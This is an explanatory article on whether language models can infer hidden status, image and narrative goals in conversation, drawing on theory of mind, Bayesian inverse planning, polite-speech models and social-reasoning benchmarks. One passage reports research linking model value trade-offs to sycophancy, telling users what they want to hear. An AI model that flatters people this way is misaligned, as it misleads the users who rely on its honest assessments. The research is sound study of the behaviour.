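# Can Language Models Infer Status, Image and Narrative Goals in Conversation?

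## What is a higher-order social goal, and how does it differ from an emotion or a desire?

A higher-order social goal is a speaker's longer-term aim for their own position among other people. Speakers pursue it through their remarks, usually without stating it. They may want to hold or raise their standing in a group (a status goal), have others see them in a certain way (an image goal), or influence which account of events, causes and blame an audience accepts (a narrative goal, or narrative control). Listeners infer these goals all the time from what a speaker chooses to mention, when, and in front of whom. Language models now interpret and take part in a great deal of human conversation, so it matters whether they can do the same. A model might correctly identify a speaker's emotions and desires but miss the social goal behind the remark.

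Suppose a manager is in a meeting about a product fault with the team repairing it, a rival manager who was in charge of the product in the spring, and the director both managers report to. She tells the team's leader, "I did flag this in March, but I'm glad the team is on it now." She is irritated, and she wants the team to fix the fault. Both are immediate states, meaning things a speaker feels, believes or wants at the moment of speaking. Neither explains why she mentioned March. The repair would go just as fast if she hadn't.

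### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. Interest in it grew after a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman searching her purse. An onlooker explains the search by assuming a desire and a belief: she wants something, perhaps her phone, and she thinks it is in the purse.

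Philosophers add intention to the pair. Donald Davidson at first held that intention is not a separate state, and that acting with an intention means favouring actions of some kind and believing that this action is of that kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he later changed his mind because people also intend things they have not begun to do. Michael Bratman stressed that an intention involves commitment, which even a strong desire can lack. The manager may have wanted for weeks to mention March, but she did not intend to until she had decided to do it.

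AI researchers have adopted this vocabulary mostly unchanged. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025), for instance, sorts the mental states that an AI agent generates before it speaks into belief, desire, intention, emotion and knowledge. A mental-state profile is a list of this kind used as a model of a person.

A higher-order social goal is a desire in the philosophers' broad sense. Wanting to outrank a rival is a desire, just as wanting a repair is. It differs in how it relates to the person's other mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), mindreading requires at least attributing attitudes, attributing their contents, and appreciating how the attitudes relate to one another. The relations matter most here. An observer may correctly recognize that the manager is irritated, wants the fault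 gone and values the director's opinion, and still need to see that she mentioned March for the sake of the director's opinion.

### Goals behind goals

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe brought out such relations by repeatedly asking "Why?". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of a man moving his arm up and down. He is pumping water to replenish the supply of a house. In her book *Intention*, Anscombe arranges these descriptions in a series, so that each one gives an intention in the action as the previous one describes it.

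The same questions, asked about the manager's fifteen-word remark, give three answers. She mentions March to remind the room that she gave a warning. She reminds them so that the director sees that she spots trouble early. She wants him to see this so that he will choose her judgement over the rival's the next time he has to decide between them.

Psychologists describe goals as a hierarchy. *How Focusing on Superordinate Goals Motivates Broad, Long-Term Goal Pursuit* (Höchli, Brügger and Messner, 2018) places concrete goals at the bottom ("do 40 push-ups on Wednesday afternoon"), general courses of action in the middle ("be in good physical shape") and superordinate goals at the top ("be healthy"). Superordinate goals concern the kind of person someone wants to be, apply across many situations and have no fixed end point. Higher-order social goals fit this description well. The manager's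 wish for a repair ends when the repair is done, but her wish to be the person whose judgement counts will still be there at next month's budget meeting. A single remark is therefore weak evidence of a higher-order goal compared with a series of remarks.

The hierarchy is a simplification, since one remark can serve several further goals at once and those goals can serve each other. Having a higher goal also doesn't mean a person is scheming. Höchli and colleagues note that an action can activate a connected higher goal outside the person's awareness, so the manager might sincerely deny any interest in her rank and could still be wrong.

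### Image, status and the story of what happened

The sociologist Erving Goffman supplied most of the vocabulary for image goals. In *Interaction Ritual* (1967), he defined face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through the stance that others take him to have adopted in an encounter. People ordinarily protect their own face and that of others, as when everyone ignores a rumbling stomach. For Goffman, keeping face is normally a condition of talk and not its objective. He compared studying face-saving to studying traffic rules, which show how people move around each other but not where they are going. Gaining face, however, can be an objective. An image goal here therefore means trying to create or improve an impression, which goes beyond ordinary tact.

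In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, Goffman borrowed a novelist's character, Preedy, an Englishman on a Spanish beach who handles his book so that anyone who looks can see it is a Spanish translation of Homer. The other bathers may form no impression of him, or may notice only that he is posing. Either way, Preedy has the goal of making an impression, so even a failed performance is evidence of that goal.

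Status is a person's standing in the eyes of a group. It is comparative, which image need not be. If the director comes to see both managers as far-sighted, the manager has the image she wanted but no higher status than her rival. Researchers define status differently. Choi and Anderson (2024), in *Be careful what you wish for*, define it as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others grant a person. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* likewise distinguishes it from power, dominance and the wish to be liked. *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, however, treats dominance as one of two routes to status and gives shaming a rival as an example. The other, gentler route is prestige. The manager's remark could be an example of either, because it displays her competence and also embarrasses the man who was in charge of the product.

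She has good reason to keep quiet about the status goal. Choi and Anderson asked 164 employed people to rate three coworkers each, and the coworkers who seemed to want status more received slightly less of it (a standardised coefficient of −0.12). A repeat with 352 people gave −0.14. Both effects are small and correlational, but the experiments that followed gave stronger evidence. Participants read about a hard-working, pleasant colleague who behaved the same way in every version, and they granted the colleague less status when the description attributed this behaviour to a desire for status. They did so mainly because they judged such people to be selfish. A speaker who wants status is therefore better off seeming to want something else, such as a working product.

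The idea of narrative control comes from what Goffman called the definition of the situation. He argued that people influence how others respond to them largely by influencing what those others think is going on. His examples mostly concern the present encounter, while a narrative goal extends the idea to what happened in the past, what caused it, and who is at fault. The manager presents an account in which someone gave a warning and nobody acted, and leaves the listeners to work out who "nobody" was.

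The remark then has at least five layers, if the suspicious reading of it is right.

| Layer | In the manager's case | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Irritation | Nothing in particular; it fades |
| Near desire | To have the problem fixed | A working product |
| Image goal | To seem far-sighted | Colleagues think that she sees trouble coming |
| Status goal | To stand above her rival | The group defers to her judgement over his |
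| Narrative goal | To place the blame on others' inaction | The group explains the delay by the ignored warning |

The right-hand column shows the plainest difference between an emotion and a goal. Irritation has a cause, but no outcome would count as achieving it. Emotions and goals are still connected. Goffman observed that people become attached to the face they claim and feel anger when somebody damages it, so the manager's irritation may come from a sense that the others slighted her in March. He also held that emotions "function as moves" in an encounter. By showing annoyance, the manager can tell the others that she had a claim to attention and that someone disregarded it. So "She is irritated" may be true but leave out what her irritation is about and what showing it does for her.

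### The same words, said innocently

The sentence alone doesn't prove any of the lower three rows. She may be answering the director, who has just asked when anyone first noticed the fault. She may be pointing the team to measurements they need in her March report. Or she may simply be relieved.

A speaker can also foresee that a remark will damage someone's standing without that being her goal. Goffman called such offences incidental, as distinct from innocent or malicious ones, because a person commits them in spite of their offensive effect but not out of spite. The manager might need an accurate date for the fault report, foresee that the date will make her rival look bad, and not much care. A variant of Anscombe's pumping man has the same structure. He learns that the water is poisoned and goes on pumping because pumping is his job. Philosophers dispute whether he poisons the household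 intentionally, but poisoning it is not what he is pumping *for*. An observer, human or machine, therefore needs more evidence than the fact that the remark hurts the rival to conclude that the manager meant to hurt him.

Speakers can exploit the ambiguity. The linguist Penelope Brown and the social scientist Stephen Levinson, who took the notion of face from Goffman, studied what they called face-threatening acts, such as criticisms and demands. The University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009) sets out the options in their scheme. The manager could go on record baldly ("You ignored my warning") or with some softening ("I know everyone was stretched, but someone should have acted on my warning"). She could go off record, with a remark ambiguous enough that nobody can hold her to a particular intent, or she could say nothing. Her actual sentence is close to off record. If the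 rival objects, she can reply that she was only giving the date and thanking the team, and he will look touchy. Goffman called this kind of hint deniable communication. It protects her, but it also makes her goal hard for an observer to establish.

### Nested beliefs

In "higher-order social goal", "higher-order" refers to a goal's place in a hierarchy of purposes. This is easy to confuse with an older use in the field, "higher-order theory of mind", which refers to beliefs about other people's beliefs. "The director thinks the fault is new" is a first-order attribution, "the manager knows the director thinks so" is second-order, and "the rival realises that the manager knows" is third-order. Children typically learn in their preschool years that someone can hold a false belief, and *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) puts the grasp of nested beliefs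 at about six to seven.

The two senses can appear together in a single passage. *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (2026), which presents a test called SocialMindChange, points out that status concerns and indirect signals shape group conversation. It concludes that models need higher-order theory of mind, which it illustrates with beliefs about beliefs, and it includes second- and third-order mental states in the test. The conclusion is reasonable up to a point, because an image goal does include other people's beliefs. Representing the manager's goal requires representing a belief within a desire, since she *wants* the director to *believe* that she is far-sighted.

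Tracking nested beliefs is not enough to identify a social goal, though. In a typical nested-belief puzzle, the story determines the answer, and the solver finds it by tracking who was in the room, who saw what and who told whom. Suppose a model does this for the meeting and correctly infers that the director had not heard about the warning, that the manager knew he had not, and that the rival had hoped it would stay that way. The model could still wrongly answer that she spoke to express relief. Her remark changes many beliefs at once (about March, about her mood, about the team's progress), and tracking them does not show which change she wanted.

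Nested beliefs can also occur without a higher-order social goal. "I thought you thought we were meeting at three" contains several, but its purpose is usually just to clear up confusion. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) cites a 2025 paper titled "LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks". Success with nested beliefs removes one possible obstacle to recognising a social goal, but it doesn't show that models can infer goals about status or image.

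### Who else is listening

The manager speaks to the team's leader, who can do little for her standing, in front of the director, whose opinion she needs. Goffman wrote that when people use talk to score points, they introduce favourable facts about themselves and unfavourable facts about others, and that an audience is "almost a necessity". If she said the same sentence to the team's leader alone in an empty corridor, the status reading would be much less plausible. If she emailed it to him and copied in the director, that reading would be plausible again. The words are the same each time, so a model given the line without a list of who heard it lacks some of the best evidence of her goal. It also lacks her glance at the director and any slight stress on "did".

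Audiences also explain why the remark has two parts. Goffman (1956) quotes William James's observation that a man has as many social selves as there are groups whose opinion he cares about, and adds that people tend to keep those groups apart so that each sees only one performance. The manager can't keep them apart in a meeting. With her rival listening, she has to be an appreciative colleague to the team ("I'm glad the team is on it now") and a reliable judge of risk to the director ("I did flag this in March") at once.

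The arrangement is risky for her too. The rival might answer that her warning was one line on page forty of a report about something else, and the director would hear that as well.

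## How can a hidden social goal be worked out from what someone says?

An observer of the meeting can't see the manager's goal, but can ask which goals would have made her likely to say what she said. Psychologists call this inverse planning, because the observer reasons back from an action to the goal behind it. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. Walking takes effort, so an onlooker can infer that she knew the Mexican truck was there and that she prefers its food. If the Mexican truck had been the only one on the street, her walk would have revealed much less about her taste.

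The method assumes that people tend to choose actions that bring them more of what they want with fewer drawbacks. A goal only has to make some actions more likely than others, so people don't have to be especially good at choosing.

### Two goals and one remark

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic:

P(goal | remark) = P(remark | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(remark)

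P(goal) is the prior, the probability that the observer gave the goal before hearing the remark. P(remark | goal) is the likelihood, the probability of the remark if the speaker had that goal. The observer finds P(remark) by multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each goal under consideration and adding the results.

Suppose the observer considers only two goals for the manager: fixing the problem, with a prior of 0.7, and looking far-sighted, with a prior of 0.3. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) Suppose also that she makes her remark about March to the team's leader in private. The remark has a probability of 0.2 if she wants to fix the problem, since she might be pointing him to her old report, and 0.1 if she wants to look far-sighted, because his opinion does little for her. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.14 for fixing the problem and 0.03 for looking far-sighted. Dividing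 0.03 by the total of 0.17 gives about 0.18, so the private remark lowers the probability that she wants to look far-sighted from 0.3 to about 0.18.

In front of the director, the probability of the remark is still 0.2 if she wants a repair, but it rises to 0.6 if she has the image goal. Multiplying by the prior probability of each goal now gives 0.14 for the repair and 0.18 for the image goal, so the probability that she has the image goal is about 0.56. If she makes a second remark of this kind at a later meeting with the director, the observer multiplies by 0.2 and 0.6 again, and that probability rises to about 0.79.

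| What the observer hears | Likelihood if she wants the problem fixed | Likelihood if she wants to look far-sighted | Probability of the image goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0.30 |
| One remark in private | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| One remark before the director | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| Two remarks before the director | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.79 |

The wording is the same in every row, so the audience and the repetition carry the evidence.

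The last row assumes that, once we fix her goal, the first remark doesn't change the probability of the second. This is often false. If the director didn't catch what she said and asked her to repeat it, she would do so whichever goal she had, and the probability of the image goal should stay at 0.56. She may also put a date on everything, in which case ten such remarks give little more evidence than one. The observer also has to count the occasions when she could have mentioned March and didn't. Using the same figures, not mentioning March to the director has a probability of 0.8 under the repair goal and 0.4 under the image goal, so one remark and one silence bring the probability of the image goal back down to about 0.39.

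The conclusion also depends on the prior. A colleague who trusts her, and gives the image goal a starting probability of 0.1, raises it to 0.25 after one public remark and only to 0.5 after two. Two reasonable people can therefore hear the same remarks and disagree about her goal.

The likelihoods are the hardest part to supply because they depend on what else she could have said. Chen and colleagues point out that an action is informative only relative to the actions a person could have taken instead. The manager could have said just "I'm glad the team is on it", so her choice to add March is worth explaining. If the director had asked when anyone first noticed the fault, nearly any honest answer would have included March. Both likelihoods would then be high and about equal, so the observer would have learned almost nothing about her goal.

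The example also treats the two goals as rivals, although she could easily have both.

### Informing, being kind and managing an impression

When people have several goals at once, it makes more sense to ask how much weight each one has. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, built a model of polite speech on this basis. In their running example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Ann thinks it deserves somewhere between zero and three hearts, and Bob has no idea which. She can say that it was, or wasn't, terrible, bad, good or amazing, which makes eight possible remarks. Each remark has a total value for her:

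value = a × informing + b × kindness + c × presentation − cost

The weights a, b and c express how much Ann cares about each goal. The four terms have exact definitions.

- **Informing** is the natural logarithm of the probability that Bob would give to Ann's real rating after hearing the remark. It is zero if he would be certain of it, and falls further below zero the less likely he would think it.
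- **Kindness** is the number of hearts that Bob would, on average, conclude his poem deserves.
- **Presentation** is the logarithm of the probability that Bob would give to Ann's having a particular mix of motives, the one she wants him to see. Yoon and colleagues call the mix φ. It runs from 0, where she cares only about kindness, to 1, where she cares only about informing.
- **Cost** grows with the length of the remark, so "It wasn't bad" costs slightly more than "It was bad".

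Suppose the poem deserves no hearts, and "It was terrible" would make Bob think there is an 80% chance it deserves zero hearts and a 20% chance it deserves one. The remark then scores ln 0.8, about −0.22, on informing and 0.2 on kindness. "It was amazing" would score far better on kindness and far worse on informing. Ann chooses each remark with probability proportional to exp(α × value), so she is more likely to choose a better remark but doesn't always choose the best one. With a larger α, she chooses the best one more often.

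Presentation is the formal counterpart of an image goal, and it makes the model more complicated. Ann could work out informing and kindness for a listener who takes every word literally, but a literal listener draws no conclusions about her motives. For presentation she has to imagine a Bob who does inverse planning on her. This Bob asks which combination of rating and motives would have led a simpler Ann, one who cares about informing and kindness but not about her image, to say those words:

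P(rating, φ | remark) ∝ P(remark | rating, φ) × P(rating) × P(φ)

This is Bayes' rule again, with ∝ meaning "proportional to". Before choosing a remark, Ann has to simulate what Bob would infer from each option. If she said "It was terrible", he would conclude that the poem is bad and that she isn't trying to be kind. "It was amazing" would leave him unsure whether the poem is superb or Ann is just being nice. "It wasn't terrible" fits neither pure honesty nor pure kindness very well, so he would probably infer some of both. The model also predicts that a speaker who wants to look honest will be harsher than one who simply is honest.

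Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people in the United States. Each read 12 scenarios, covering every combination of four ratings and three goals (to be informative, to be kind, or both), and chose what Ann would say. When the work was bad and Ann had both goals, people used the indirect "It wasn't …" form more than they did for either goal alone. The full model explained 97% of the variance in their choices. Without presentation, it explained 92% and failed to reproduce the strong preference for "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad" about the worst work. Leaving out presentation also worsened the fit more than leaving out kindness did. A comparison that penalises models for extra flexibility favoured the full version over its nearest competitor by at least 50,000 to one. Simpler accounts of politeness use only two terms. *The alignment model of indirect communication*, for example,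 describes politeness models as a weighted sum of informing the listener and pleasing them, which is enough to make "not bad" a sensible answer to a poet.

Yoon and colleagues then estimated the weights that best accounted for people's choices.

| Goal that the instructions gave Ann | Informing | Kindness | Presentation | Mix she wants Bob to see (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
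| Be kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Be both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Presentation has the largest weight in every row, although the instructions never mentioned Ann's image. The weights are hard to compare because the terms have different units (hearts for kindness, logarithms of probabilities for the other two), and 0.62 doesn't mean that image made up 62% of her motive. Participants chose among eight short remarks for a fictional woman, which is very different from speaking in a meeting at work.

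The manager would fit the same equation with some changes. The trait she wants the director to infer is foresight, and the weight on her rival's feelings may be zero or even negative. Yoon and colleagues modelled cooperative speakers, and they expect plausible deniability to matter more where interests conflict, as they do here.

To work out the hidden goal of a speaker like this, an observer must reason one level further, about how she thinks a listener will reason about her. Yoon and colleagues mention this further level in a note but leave it out of their model because they consider such reasoning "reserved for very special relationships", though people may also use it in office politics.

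### The polite-speech model applied to language models

The polite-speech model turns a set of choices into weights, so researchers can apply it to anything that makes such choices. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same kind of scenario and the same eight remarks, but they used a scale of one to five stars in place of hearts and left out the polite-speech model's term for the effort of speaking. They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all much older than the strongest models of late 2026.

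Models that reasoned before answering leaned further towards looking informative. On the scale from 0 to 1, φ was about 0.23 higher with a small reasoning budget than with none, and a medium budget raised it no further. Assigning models a goal in the prompt shifted their weights in the expected directions, and by more than the same goals shift people's. Models told to make someone feel good rather than inform them put more weight on presentation and less on informing, and φ moved sharply towards looking kind, but the weight on actual kindness stayed low. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this combination for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They haven't yet tested this prediction on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

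They also tracked two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, through training on human or synthetic preferences. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the preference data or training algorithm.

All of this measures how models make trade-offs in choosing their own words much more than how they read other people. In one version of the task, the model predicts what a third person would say, which comes closer. But the prompt states that person's real opinion, and often her goal too, so the model only has to get from the goal to the remark, while inferring a hidden goal means working back from the remark to the goal. The weights also don't establish how a model arrives at its choices. A model with a high weight on presentation chooses words *as if* it were simulating a listener, but it might do this by copying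 the phrasing of polite people.

In *Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models* (2025), Zhao and Hawkins ran the same task on a wider range of model sizes. The correlation with people's choices was 0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.83 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and about zero for 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Even the better-performing models tended to settle on one remark per situation, while people spread their choices over several. When people and models wrote their own feedback instead of choosing from fixed options, human judges preferred the models' version in 66% of comparisons, though Zhao and Hawkins acknowledge that the judges may partly have been rewarding length or a more formal tone. Here too, the models produced tactful remarks but were not asked to explain anyone else's.

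### What people will give up for an image

The likelihoods in the meeting example assumed that an image goal matters more in front of the right audience. *Taking others for granted* (Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg, 2025) tested this assumption directly, along with two related ones. In its model, a person's choice depends on their own reward, the other person's reward, and a presentational term, which measures the gap between what the other person will believe about them after the action and what they would like that person to believe. (The gap is calculated as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.) The model implies that people should make less effort for their image when the other person already thinks well of them, when that person's mind is hard to change, or when nobody is looking.

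In the experiment, 99 British and American participants played a traveller on the way to a work meeting. A computer-controlled character asked them to deliver an item, such as a letter, to a friend in another village. The longest road went through that village, so the character would know that the item had arrived, but the traveller would miss the meeting. The shortest road got the traveller to the meeting on time, but the character would know that the item had not arrived. On a middle road, the traveller could choose whether to deliver it, and the character would never find out. The character's face, which ranged from very unhappy to very happy, showed how much it trusted the traveller. In a practice phase, participants learned which characters changed their minds easily, rarely or never.

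Participants delivered the item about 50% of the time for characters who already trusted them, compared with 79% for neutral characters and 77% for distrustful ones. They delivered it 79% of the time for characters who changed their minds easily, 69% for those with firmer views and 63% for those who never changed their minds. Their average lateness, on a scale from 1 (on time) to 4, was 2.87 when the character was present and 1.92 when it was away.

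All three patterns match the formula's predictions, but the sacrifices were imaginary. Everyone received £4.50 whatever they chose, and being late only displeased a fictional boss. Btesh and colleagues also concede that people may have learned in the practice phase to associate certain characters with certain roads, without reasoning about beliefs. The full model explained an average of 62% of the variance, compared with 25% for a version without the presentational term. Its figure was 76% for about half of the participants and 22% for the other half.

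If the results hold up in real conversation, the director's current opinion of the manager is part of the evidence about her goal. She has most reason to bring up March if he doubts her judgement and might still change his mind. If he already admires her foresight, she may not mention March even if she very much wants to keep his good opinion, so her silence wouldn't show that she has no image goal.

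### Reading someone else's image goal

In a later experiment, reported in *Action understanding with presentational goals* (Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg, 2026), 100 people in the United States took the observer's role. They viewed 16 short picture stories about three characters, Red, Green and Purple. In the opening scene, Purple sees Red and Green each reveal whether they prefer apples or oranges. Red then chooses a fruit before Green twice, once while Purple is away and once while Purple is watching. After each story, participants rated how Red feels about Green, how much Red cares what Purple thinks, and what Red wants Purple to think.

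In one story, both Red and Green like apples. Red takes the only apple when Purple is away but leaves it for Green when Purple is watching. People concluded that Red wants Purple to believe that Red likes Green, but they were unsure whether Red does. When Red instead left the apple for Green while Purple was away and took it while Purple was watching, they concluded that Red likes Green and wants to hide it.

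An inverse-planning model with a presentational term came close to these judgements. Across the stories, its correlation with people's average answers was 0.96 for what Red wants Purple to think and 0.88 for how Red feels about Green, but only 0.52 for how much Red cares about Purple's opinion. That last correlation rose to 0.97 after Btesh and colleagues made two changes they hadn't planned in advance. One was to assume that some people follow a simple rule: if Red acts differently when Purple is watching, Red cares.

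That rule is a reason to be cautious about the whole account. A statistical model that used the features of each story, with no reasoning about minds, predicted people's average answers about as well. It was much worse at predicting the spread of their answers, such as when they split into two groups. So people read presentational goals systematically, and more readily than Yoon and colleagues' remark about special relationships would suggest, but they may rely partly on a shortcut. A language model could learn the same shortcut, which would work well enough on stories that show the same person with and without an audience but would be useless for a single remark in a single meeting.

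### How the relationship changes the evidence

The same action can also mean different things between friends and between strangers. Chen and colleagues brought this into inverse planning in six experiments with 1,554 participants. People read stories in which two characters either share something or don't. At the food truck, for example, the pair can walk away, fetch a knife and divide a burrito, or both bite into it. The model splits the cost of each action into physical effort and social discomfort:

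discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk is how far the action exposes the two people to each other, intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy increases. So biting into the same burrito causes discomfort for two new colleagues but almost none for a couple.

Participants' inferences followed this logic. When two people in a formal relationship shared food, participants took it as strong evidence that the pair wanted the food, since they had put up with some discomfort to get it. When the relationship was unknown, participants inferred that two people who bit into the same burrito were close, but less so if the two were very hungry or the nearest knife was far away. These alternative explanations weakened the inference, as the director's question would in the manager's case. The model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with people's average changes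 of belief for the food stories. Weights from those stories worked nearly as well on stories about sharing a bed, comparing salaries or describing a painful breakup. Versions of the model without the relationship, or without desire and effort, did not reproduce these patterns.

Chen and colleagues used a language model to propose actions that the characters could have taken instead and to score each one for reward, effort and risk. A separate probabilistic model then did the Bayesian calculation. Using a language model makes it easier to generate the alternative actions, at least for everyday scenes.

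By the same reasoning, saying "I did flag this in March" does the manager little harm if she and her rival are old friends who tease each other, and more if they barely know each other. With a near-stranger, she would need a stronger motive to say it. But the model can't represent that motive, because it treats each pair as one planner with a shared aim, so neither person can try to impress or outdo the other. A formal relationship also isn't the same as a difference in rank.

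### How tests decide what the goal really was

Btesh and colleagues could compare people's answers about Red with a model's but not with the truth, because nobody had decided what Red wanted. A test of language models needs an answer key, and researchers have four main ways to get one for hidden goals.

Researchers can assign the goals in advance. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) draws on simulated social scenarios that give each of two speakers a distinct goal, and has GPT-4o play both parts. *DialToM* (2026) uses, among other sources, 1,017 conversations between pairs of people in which one had to persuade the other to donate part of their payment to charity. The assigned goals establish what the speakers were told to do, but not that every remark served that purpose or that the speakers had no other aim. A persuader may also want to seem generous, or to finish quickly and collect the payment. In Yoon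 and colleagues' results, the best account of people's choices gave a large weight to a goal that no instruction had mentioned. If a language model inferred that extra goal, its answer would be scored as wrong against the assigned goals.

Games with secret roles provide another kind of answer key. *MISID* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,962 segments of talk from deception games in which players vote each other out. The rules determine which side a player is on, and therefore which outcome that player is supposed to want. The rules and the game record can also show whether a statement is a lie, such as a player's claim about their own role. They don't show why a player accused one opponent rather than another, or whether a joke was meant to win trust or just to get a laugh. Language models drafted the labels for these hidden intentions and four people checked them, so that part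 of the key is an interpretation.

Expert readings can cover subtler cases. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) takes the answers to its 1,592 questions from 47 hours of video commentary by one analyst of the Chinese palace drama *Empresses in the Palace*. A careful expert who knows the whole plot can show that a reading makes sense of a line and of what comes after it, but it is still one person's reading. About two-thirds of the answers have some support from another source, nearly always an English-language podcast whose hosts are interpreting the same scenes. The novel behind the drama could come closest to settling a motive because it includes characters' private thoughts, but only 28 of the questions cite it.

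The remaining method is to ask several people and use their shared judgement. For *MultivationBench*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) had three trained annotators label the motives of characters in picture stories, with status and power among the possible answers. Their votes show what attentive readers infer from the evidence on the page. That is a fair standard for a language model given the same evidence, but readers who agree can all be wrong, particularly about a speaker who hides their goals well. *MultivationBench* allows for mixed motives by accepting more than one correct answer. In a test that accepts only one, the answer marked correct may be only the most prominent of several true ones.

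Speakers can also be asked about their own goals, but their answers may be unreliable too. Research on emotions, which should be easier to report than social goals, illustrates the problem. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants in customer-service conversations labelled their own emotions, and outside annotators labelled them too. Agreement between the two averaged about 0.21, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found similar gaps in social media posts, often where the text gave few clues. One writer introduced a pet dove with a smiley and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. But the researchers also judged some of the writers' own labels to be spurious, and most of the posts with such labels were among the bad mismatches.

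Choi and Anderson found that people grant less status to those who seem to want it, which gives speakers an extra reason to misreport status goals. Speakers may also be unaware that they have such a goal. The manager's explanation of why she mentioned March would be useful evidence, but an observer would also have to ask what goal the explanation itself served.

Researchers could combine the methods by telling an actor to seem far-sighted, asking readers who don't know this what she is after, and keeping only the remarks for which the readers' answers match the instruction. The resulting answer key would be more trustworthy than one made with either method alone, but it would leave out remarks in which she hid her goal well enough to fool the readers.

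## Do models find status harder to recognise than simpler motives?

Models do find status harder to recognise on one large test, MultivationBench, which measures how well they identify why characters in picture stories act as they do. Chung and colleagues gave it to eight models, which on average scored about 50 to 60% on motives such as eating, safety and romance, but only about 20 to 30% on status and independence. The researchers suggest that a single picture can reveal hunger or danger, while evidence of status builds up over a story. That would fit the manager, whose second remark about March gave an observer better evidence than her first. But the test results do little to support this explanation, and the gap could have other causes.

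### A thousand stories and sixteen desires

The test has 1,000 stories, from short social-media-style sequences to longer cinematic ones, averaging seven pictures each. Its questions cover 4,023 visible actions by characters. The possible motives come from two psychological theories. An eight-level version of Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs runs from physical needs and safety, through love and belonging and then esteem, to self-actualisation and beyond. Steven Reiss's list has sixteen basic desires, including eating, romance, power and status.

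Each behaviour comes with four questions, which makes 16,092 in all. In two of them, the model matches the behaviour to the theories' standard definitions. In the other two, the "practical" questions, the options are motives written for the scene, one for each need or desire. For a woman on a road trip, the eating option is that she hopes to enjoy special meals, and the status option is that she "hopes to elevate her adventurous image". This status option is closer to an image goal than to a wish for higher rank, so "status" in this test covers some of both. Narrative control has no label of its own, so the manager's remark about March could go under status, power (the desire to influence), vengeance (which includes the desire to compete) or acceptance (the desire for approval).

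Since several motives can be correct, the instructions are to select all that apply, and Chung and colleagues score the answers in two ways. Exact match gives credit only if the model selects every motive in the answer key and no others. F1 gives partial credit:

F1 = 2 × (correct motives selected) ÷ (motives selected + motives in the key)

Suppose the answer key for the manager's remark contained status and power.

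| Model's answer | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Status, power | 1 | 1.00 |
| Status, power, acceptance | 0 | 0.80 |
| Status | 0 | 0.67 |
| Curiosity | 0 | 0.00 |

F1 penalises an extra motive less than a missing one. If the answer key contains one motive and a model selects two, one of them correct, it scores 0.67. Picking one of those two at random would score 0.5 on average.

The eight models date from 2024 and 2025, and several are small or built for speed. The human scores come from the combined votes of three graduate students in computer science, so one person would probably score somewhat lower.

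| Question type | Best model, exact match | People, exact match | Best model, F1 | People, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maslow, definitions | 47.5% (Phi-4-multimodal) | 70.6% | 63.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 81.5% |
| Maslow, practical | 52.9% (Phi-4-multimodal) | 78.6% | 63.2% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 87.6% |
| Reiss, definitions | 38.3% (Llama 4 Maverick) | 60.7% | 48.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 74.2% |
| Reiss, practical | 30.7% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 63.9% | 46.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 72.9% |

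Grok and Gemini models also helped to write the practical options. Models from these two families scored higher overall but had no clear extra advantage on the practical questions, so their role in writing the options probably doesn't explain much.

### Does status need evidence from the whole story?

Chung and colleagues introduce the test with an example in which Debbie is managing a formal dinner. Oliver checks his phone while they talk, which leaves her disengaged, and she reaches for a phone too. According to the answer key, her motive at this point is curiosity. Two pictures later, the phone shows a photograph of several people. She is now looking at family photographs to feel close to people who aren't there, so the correct answer changes to love and belonging, and a model that still answers curiosity gets the question wrong.

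The example shows how later evidence can change the best reading of an action, but most of that evidence comes from a single photograph. Her isolation at the dinner adds some, but a viewer who saw only the photograph on the screen might well guess that she misses her family.

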